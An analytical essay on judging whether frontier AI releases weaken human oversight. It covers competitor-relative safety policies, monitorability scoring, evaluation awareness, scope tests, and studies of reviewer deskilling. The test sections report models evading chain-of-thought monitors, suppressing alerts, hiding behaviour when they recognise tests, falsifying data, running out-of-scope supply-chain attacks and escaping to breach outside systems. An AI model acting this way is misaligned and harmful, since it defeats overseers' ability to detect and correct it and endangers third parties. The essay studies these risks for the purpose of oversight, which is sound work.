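When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

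The case for the clause is strongest when the risk is misuse. Once criminals can get a dangerous capability from an unguarded model, they will use that model, and strict safeguards on OpenAI's will mostly inconvenience honest users.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework had singled out this clause. The clause ties OpenAI's standard to that of a less careful company, so OpenAI could stay slightly more protective than its weakest competitor while both became steadily less safe. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because a competitor's release has already raised the overall risk and each further adjustment adds only a little.

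The clause's wording may change. OpenAI later published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new laws, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anyone who relies on or objects to the clause should check the wording in force on the day of the release.

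### Absolute and marginal risk at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy starts from absolute risk, the danger its models still pose after safeguards, whatever other developers do. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping this risk acceptable regardless of its competitors. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

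Anthropic still has to analyse absolute risk in its risk reports, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own addition to the total is small. It may argue that its systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it partly relies on this argument when the risk across the industry is high, its report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
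- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from going ahead
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, must approve it too.

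Anthropic has amended version 3 of the policy four times. The changelog for version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, lists no change to these rules. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can pause development even when the policy does not require it.

GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, gives a qualified defence of the change. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, objecting that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He credits the company with announcing this in advance, but says that it broke promises people had relied on and that this makes future coordination harder.

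Each company's rule has a safeguard that could improve the other. OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has released a system, and outsiders can verify a release. Anthropic's marginal argument could refer to systems that nobody outside another company has seen, but Anthropic has to discuss the absolute risk alongside the comparison, so readers can see when a release adds only a little to a risk that is already large.

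The reasoning behind both rules applies better to misuse than to damage to oversight. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, so a second may add little. But a second popular assistant can reach people who never used the first, and some of them will stop checking its work. An assessor should accept the argument that "others have already done it" only where later releases add little harm.

### How small losses add up

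Suppose a release fails the test only if it lowers an indicator of oversight by more than 5 per cent from its level just before the release. If each release lowers the indicator by 3 per cent, every release passes, but after ten releases the indicator has fallen to about 74 per cent of its starting value (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.737). Environmental law deals with the same problem under the name "cumulative effects".

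The table shows how each of three obvious remedies would work for the same ten releases if the limit stays at 5 per cent and the indicator doesn't recover between releases.

| Rule | What happens to the ten releases | Final level of the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each release with the level just before it | All ten pass | 74 per cent |
| Compare with a fixed baseline | One passes and nine fail | 97 per cent |
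| Divide a shared budget into ten equal shares | None passes, unless one developer buys enough shares from others | 100 or 97 per cent |
| Assess all releases jointly after every five | Five pass before the assessors stop the rest | 86 per cent |

**A fixed baseline** stops the decline early. The second release fails because it would take the indicator to 0.97² ≈ 0.941, a total fall of 5.9 per cent. But the second developer's model does no more damage than the first developer's, and rewarding whoever releases first gives companies another reason to hurry. A looser limit would only postpone the problem. If the permitted fall were 15 per cent, five releases would pass and the sixth would fail.

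**A shared budget** removes the advantage of coming first, because a regulator or a group of developers divides the permitted loss in advance. For ten releases to leave the indicator at 95 per cent, each can lower it by at most 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5 per cent. A developer whose model would lower it by 3 per cent can cut that loss to a sixth, perhaps by paying to train more reviewers, or buy five shares to add to its own. This gives every developer a reason to do less harm. However, the scheme requires estimating each model's effect to within a fraction of a per cent, which is probably beyond any current measure of oversight. It also has to bind companies that would rather not join, since two releases by an outsider that each lowered the indicator by 3 per cent would use up the whole budget.

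**A periodic joint assessment** is easier to carry out. A survey's sampling error can hide a fall of 3 per cent, but a fall of 14 per cent after five releases is much easier to detect. Assessors can also catch effects that no study of a single model would show, as when one company's model floods an agency with long reports and another's summarises them badly. However, they find the damage only after it has happened, when nobody can recall published weights. More frequent assessments would help, since a check after two releases would find the fall at 5.9 per cent.

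Joint assessments don't work if each starts from a new baseline. With a limit of 15 per cent, both batches of five would pass and the indicator would again end at 74 per cent. The most practical approach is probably to hold frequent joint assessments against one fixed baseline. These don't require a precise figure for each model, but somebody must still have the power to stop the next release.

### What a developer can know about its rivals

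A developer can learn a lot about its rivals' released models by testing them, reading their system cards and, if the weights are public, studying the weights. It knows much less about the models its rivals have not released, or when they plan to release them.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and described three unreleased models, whose training runs had finished between July and October 2026. A competitor that judged Anthropic by its released products would have left these models out of its baseline.

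The published findings fill only part of this gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave other developers to guess how close Anthropic is to its next release.

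A developer's estimate of a competitor's pace deserves little confidence, because developers find it hard to judge even their own. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic admits that it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A company and an evaluator with access to its data can also disagree about the company's pace. In August, Anthropic said that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

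This uncertainty could bias a baseline either way, since a developer may overlook a rival's secret model or imagine one that does not exist. But a developer that wants to release has a reason to assume that its rivals will too. Suppose that an oversight indicator stands at 100, that a release by either of two companies alone would lower it to 94, and that releases by both would lower it to 92. If p is the chance that the rival releases, a company's expected marginal effect is 6(1 − p) + 2p, or 6 − 4p points. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the effect is 5.2 points, which exceeds a limit of 5. If the company puts the chance at 90 per cent, it estimates an effect of 2.4 points and the release passes. The rival can reason in the same way, so that both release and the indicator falls by 8 points, although each company expected its own release to lower it by only 2.4.

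The calculation also assumes that the rival's plans don't depend on the company's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks a leading company can still reduce the overall risk, because its good practices put pressure on others to copy them, and he compares the result with a world without Anthropic. That comparison is useful for judging a whole company, but not for determining whether a particular release does harm. If the rival in the example has a 20 per cent chance of releasing when the company holds back, but a 90 per cent chance when the company releases, the expected scores are 98.8 and 92.2. The marginal effect is then 6.6 points, more than if there were no rival.

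Ignorance about competitors can also determine whether a company's commitments apply. Anthropic has committed to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated research until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment holds only while Anthropic has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold, on the basis of the models it expects to build. If those models are imminent, the commitment to delay will depend on evidence about competitors whose work Anthropic can't observe, so secrecy at one company weakens the commitments of another.

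An assessor can limit the bias by working out how likely a rival's release would have to be for the company to pass. In the example, that probability is at least 25 per cent, and the company should have to give evidence for it. The company should also write down which rival it expects to release a model, what kind of model, and by what date, so that others can later compare the forecast with what happened. An evaluator with access to several developers could check such a forecast without revealing any developer's plans. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so it could not show whether a competitor was about to release a similar model.

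## What tests of the model can show

A developer can test its own model directly, though it has to guess what its rivals will do. For oversight, the most useful tests measure how well a monitor can catch the model misbehaving, whether the model can tell that it is being tested, and how often it goes beyond what its users authorised. Most of the recent figures compare GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

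### How to score monitorability

To measure monitorability, OpenAI gives a model a task and lets a second model, the monitor, read its reasoning, its actions or both. The monitor has to answer a question about what the first model did. Researchers then compare the monitor's answer with the correct one. The suite of tests, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025, has three parts:

- In intervention tests, researchers change something about the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the model's answer.
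- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome tests concern something researchers can verify in the result, such as whether a model cheated on a programming task. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, g-mean², combines the true positive rate (the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags) and the true negative rate (the share of cases without it that the monitor clears). The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so its square is simply the product:

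g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score multiplies the rate at which a monitor flags bad cases by the rate at which it clears innocent ones. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing, and one that flags cases at random can score at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An assessor should ask for both rates, because very different monitors can get the same score. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of bad cases but raises false alarms on 40 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.54, and so does one that misses 40 per cent of bad cases but raises false alarms on only 10 per cent of innocent ones.

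Scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable. OpenAI leaves out results for interventions that had a detectable effect in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, whereas *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same metric with a cut-off of 5 per cent.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler measure that doesn't require staged misbehaviour. A language model rates ordinary reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same output). Several frontier models of the time scored well. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, warn that their measure does not replace tests against a model trying to evade its monitor.

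### A decline over two releases

When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots the monitorability scores against the length of the model's reasoning, because monitors generally do better when a model writes out more of it.

| What the monitor can see | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
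|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

The last row matters most because OpenAI's working monitors see all three. Most of the decline in the first row occurred because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, so the evidence was missing. In a few tests, including one on destructive actions, Astra scored lower even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. Some of the apparent gain in the second row was not a real improvement. In one test, Astra was no less inclined to hide a violation but scored higher because it was worse at hiding it.

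OpenAI also measured how well a model can control its written reasoning, because a model that can do this might be able to keep evidence out of its reasoning. Each task pairs a standard benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. The models were instructed to control their reasoning, so these results don't show whether they would do so unprompted.

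In another test, OpenAI told models to secretly carry out sabotage in a replica of its own systems. Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the model's reasoning, but it almost never evaded a specialised monitor that saw the full record. It sometimes prevented OpenAI's production monitoring from raising the most urgent kind of alert.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The overview gives no rate, so readers can't tell from it how large the change is. Mowshowitz concludes that this kind of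 monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors which also see actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It reports from AISI's own testing that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so the evidence of a decline no longer comes only from OpenAI.

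What none of this can establish is how well monitors catch misbehaviour that researchers have not thought to stage.

### Whether a model knows it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. Researchers usually measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test.

OpenAI replayed tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol complete them in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. The figure was 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models doing real work.

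Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own test environments. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, against 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 with the same amount of reasoning. Astra's rate rose to 50.6 per cent when it reasoned for as long as it could. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra voiced awareness so often and Apollo had only three days for testing.

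A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at its normal rate. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, then:

normal rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − a)

The model's normal rate is twice the measured rate if it recognises half the tests, and 20 times the measured rate if it recognises 95 per cent of them.

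The published rates cannot supply *a*, because they count only awareness that the model writes down. A model that writes less may seem less aware than it is, so falling monitorability also makes this measurement less reliable. OpenAI considers a different check more informative, because the original traffic came from a mix of models. In this check, a judge model compared pairs of records, one real and one simulated. It mistook Astra's simulated record for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it could not tell them apart.

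Models that are aware they may be being tested can behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how somebody will grade or monitor them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore show fairly well which of two models behaves better while being wrong about how often each behaves well.

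GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's overview, so its test results need more caution still.

### How often a model exceeds its scope

Tests of scope measure how often a model does something nobody authorised when that would let it finish its task. OpenAI ran several, without the safeguards it uses in its products.

AISI ran another test before Astra's release. It measured how often models completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed one.

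| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to work around a warning or access block (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted out-of-scope target during a very hard hacking task (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% |
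| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in a simulation (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's tests make Astra look much safer than Sol, while AISI's test makes it look much more dangerous. The third and fifth rows are especially hard to reconcile, because both involve difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI planted only two possible targets, and cautions that a rate of zero on that test is limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's simulation included a whole imitation internet. No single number describes a model's tendency to exceed its scope, so an average of the five rows would be meaningless. An assessor should give most weight to the test that most closely resembles how customers will use the model.

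AISI deliberately made the conditions tempting. The model faced a hard cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The classifiers that normally block such attacks were off, and other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so no real system was at risk.

The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In an earlier AISI count, reported by OpenAI, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. It is unclear why the later figure of 29.2 per cent is more than twice the earlier 12 per cent. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack even after AISI had limited the scope to listed, local systems.

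AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that Astra may have known it was in a simulation. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly took to be fake, the results would be much weaker evidence about real-world behaviour. But other models have attacked real targets. In a separate AISI exercise with seven models and 122 runs, some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The software developer Simon Willison notes that most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. He finds them unsurprising, since AISI had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the classifiers. Those conditions are a good reason not to apply the incident rates to a product with its safeguards on, but they matter much less for published weights.

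The fourth row has a different weakness, because OpenAI identified serious misbehaviour by having a monitor judge the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. If the two models misbehaved equally often and every flag was correct, the monitor must have caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's (34 ÷ 73 ≈ 0.47). A drop that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference.

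### What 300 runs without a failure can prove

Several of Astra's results are zeros. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For 300 runs:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1 per cent, which would mean up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. After n runs without a failure, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million such runs.

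Even this upper bound is often too low. If the 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model always behaves the same way on a given task, the test contains only 30 independent observations and the bound rises to about 9.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the model recognises them as tests, or if customers give it a kind of task that the tests didn't cover, more runs of the same tests won't make the bound more reliable.

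### Missed harm and false alarms

Failures are less dangerous if somebody catches them in time. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. The table shows what happens if the monitor's detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent.

| | 90% detection | 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 20 |
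| Harmful actions flagged | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Share of alerts that are genuine | 0.89% | 0.79% |
| g-mean² | 0.891 | 0.792 |

The monitorability score falls by only a ninth, but the number of harmful actions that get past the monitor doubles.

The false alarms may be the bigger problem. If each alert takes five minutes to review, 10,079 alerts take about 840 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. Reviewers see roughly 125 false alarms for every genuine alert. If they get used to dismissing alerts and wrongly dismiss half of the 80 genuine ones, another 40 harmful actions go uncorrected, four times as many as the weaker monitor adds.

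Companies reduce the load by putting more software between the monitor and the reviewers. Business Today reports that OpenAI uses probes of a model's internal activity, then reviewer models, then agents that investigate the full record and decide whether to alert a person. When OpenAI replayed the attack on Hugging Face through the new system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. These times are encouraging, but they come from cases the system caught, so they don't show how often it misses one.

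Better behaviour can also make up for weaker monitoring. If harmful actions fell from 100 to 47 while the share that the monitor missed rose from 10 to 20 per cent, it would miss 9.4 actions instead of 10. OpenAI justified releasing Astra on similar grounds, arguing that the model respects restrictions better than Sol and that monitoring is an additional layer of protection. But some of the evidence for better behaviour comes from monitors reading the model's reasoning, so weaker monitoring also makes that evidence less reliable. OpenAI accepts that if monitoring continues to weaken, it will soon be much less confident of detecting many forms of misbehaviour. It says that beyond a certain limit it will not accept further decline without new evidence of alignment.

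### Why a model can pass every test and still do damage

Most of these tests use only AI models, with no radiologists, judges or caseworkers taking part. One model does the task, a second monitors it, and others may simulate the outside world. The tests therefore mainly provide evidence about harm that begins with the model misbehaving or becoming harder to monitor. They do not measure whether courts can keep up with the documents people write with the model, whether it lets a ministry ignore its staff, or whether regulators will have time to study the next model.

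If a model often exceeds its scope in tests that closely resemble customer use, an assessor has grounds to restrict the release without studying users. A good result is much less conclusive, and good behaviour can even contribute to the damage. Astra asked for permission in 81 per cent of the runs that AISI analysed for this behaviour, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is an improvement in the model, but frequent requests also add to approval fatigue.

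Suppose a model for reading medical scans never exceeds its scope, explains its reasoning clearly and makes a mistake in 1 per cent of cases. In its first year, radiologists catch 90 per cent of those mistakes. After several years of finding it almost always right, they catch 50 per cent. The number of mistakes that reach patients rises from 100 to 500 in every 100,000 scans. Because the model has not changed, its test scores would be the same throughout, and somebody would have to test the radiologists to discover the decline.

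## Measuring the people and institutions that do the overseeing

The most direct way to test radiologists is to slip AI-written reports with known mistakes into their ordinary work and count how many of the mistakes they correct. The same method works for people who review code, benefit claims or court filings. It also gives the total number of errors the reviewers could have found, which routine records lack.

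An assessor can find an indicator for a component of oversight capacity by imagining that the component has failed and asking what they could then count. The count needs a denominator, since a hospital that reports more errors may simply have treated more patients. It should also be hard to fake. For example, reviewers who know their manager tracks how long they spend on each document can leave it open while they do something else.

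| Component | Possible indicator | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Share of serious errors that overseers find before outsiders report them | Incident records that name who noticed first |
| Understanding | Share of planted errors that people catch without AI | Regular tests during ordinary work |
| Time and attention | Minutes of human review per item, and share of items with a written human comment | Work logs |
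| Authority to stop or correct | Share of justified objections that changed the outcome, and how long that took | Decision records |
| Independence | How often people accept AI advice that is wrong | Experiments that mix good and bad advice |

Researchers have learned most about attention, understanding and independence, and very little about authority.

### Twice as much code to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2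 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

If each developer still has the same amount of time for reviewing, then:

time for each pull request = 1 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 48 per cent of the former time

A reviewer who used to spend half an hour on a change now has about 14 minutes. This matches the company's totals, in which pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by a factor of only 1.5 (1.5 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.48). The changes also became longer. Each developer changed 12,505 lines a month in April 2026, up from 5,246, so the time available for each line fell to about 42 per cent of what it had been.

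The reviewers did not respond by giving every change half as much attention. They left more of the changes to software.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept up the careful part of the work, commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. But the total number of pull requests tripled, and almost all of the additional ones received no human comment. As a result, the number without a human comment roughly quadrupled, and the number that no human reviewed at all grew about ninefold.

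This evidence comes from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and a comment is only a rough sign of attention. Two other findings seem to point the other way, but both compare AI-written code with human-written code, so they are compatible with a decline in the scrutiny that all code receives. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it studied drew more comments, on average, than those from people. He and colleagues also found about 9 per cent more human comments on AI-written changes than on other changes by the same developer in the same month.

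Open-source projects also show signs of thin review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as output grew. Software wrote about half of the comments at the company in He's study, so anyone who repeats these counts should first remove automated comments.

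### What a flat revert rate can hide

At the company, the share of pull requests that developers accepted fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) also fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

A revert requires both a mistake and somebody who notices it:

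revert rate = share of changes with a serious mistake × share of those mistakes that somebody notices and undoes

If 4 per cent of changes contain a serious mistake and developers revert half of those changes, the revert rate is 2 per cent. If 8 per cent contain one and developers revert a quarter of those, the rate is still 2 per cent. A steady revert rate can therefore mean either that quality held or that mistakes doubled while people became half as good at noticing them. A very large rise in mistakes would probably have shown up anyway, because customers complain when software stops working, but slow damage, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, would not have.

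The company's other records don't settle the question. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers' bug fixes had grown 2.6 times and their pull requests overall 1.8 times. The faster growth in bug fixes could mean that the AI was introducing more bugs or that developers finally had time to fix old ones. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin.

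To separate the two explanations, independent engineers could re-examine a random sample of old changes in depth, without knowing who or what wrote and reviewed them. The company could also trace each outage and security incident to the change that caused it, and record the time between the two. If that time grows, mistakes are going unnoticed for longer.

It is even possible to estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose two people independently review the same code. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of what the first found (10 of 20), so the second reviewer's 15 errors are probably about half of all the errors there are:

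estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together, the two reviewers found 25 different errors, which leaves about five that both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle errors, so the method works poorly with two copies of the same AI reviewer.

### Skill when the AI is off

The best-known study of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of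 the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study shows why before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways that the records don't capture, or the doctors may have been more tired. The two centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance if their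 earlier results were unusually good. But the later group included more men, in whom doctors usually find more adenomas, and the fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted patients in whom a doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

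| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. But the inexperienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

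Both studies are small for the question. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about this many examinations:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 30 to 25 per cent takes about 1,250 examinations in each group. No group in either study was that large, and groups should be larger still when each doctor does many examinations.

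Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. The Polish situation is more relevant to assessing a release as long as the model stays in use. The Norwegian design also matters, because it tests whether an institution could go back to its old method.

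### Deference, persuasion and surrendered judgement

Researchers can measure deference more cleanly than loss of skill, because they can decide in an experiment when the AI is wrong. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* describes automation bias as doctors both accepting bad recommendations and dismissing good ones. Researchers have to count both mistakes, because someone who ignores the AI entirely would get a perfect score on a test that counts only the first.

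Merely expecting help may change how people work. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that people checking mammograms for breast cancer detected less when they expected AI support. In a randomised experiment on programmers learning an unfamiliar code library, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that using AI impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, without saving significant time on average. Bodkin and colleagues report that result and also cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less. Deference therefore depends partly on how an organisation treats its reviewers, so the same model could do more damage in one hospital than in another.

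A model can also win agreement by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

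The AI's advantage seems to come from producing more information, faster. Once the researchers limited it to human speed and human message lengths, coached experts could match it. The experiments did not involve safety reviewers, so they don't show that a model could talk one into approving bad work, but they do suggest an inexpensive test. An organisation could randomly assign reviewers to see either a model's output alone or the output with the model's written argument for it, then compare how many faulty outputs each group approves. If reviewers who see the argument approve more faulty outputs, limiting its length might help.

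*Who's in Charge?* provides the best figures on how often people hand over their judgement in everyday life. It used Claude models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for the danger that the assistant distorts what users believe, makes their moral judgements for them, or takes over decisions that involve their values. The most common danger, distorted beliefs, was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, users showed signs, such as later regret, of having acted against their own values. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 18,000 a day.

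About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Users also gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so user satisfaction is a misleading indicator of independence.

These rates are uncertain. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as mild would still count as a match. The researchers saw only single conversations and would have missed any regret that users expressed elsewhere.

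### A court that receives invented cases

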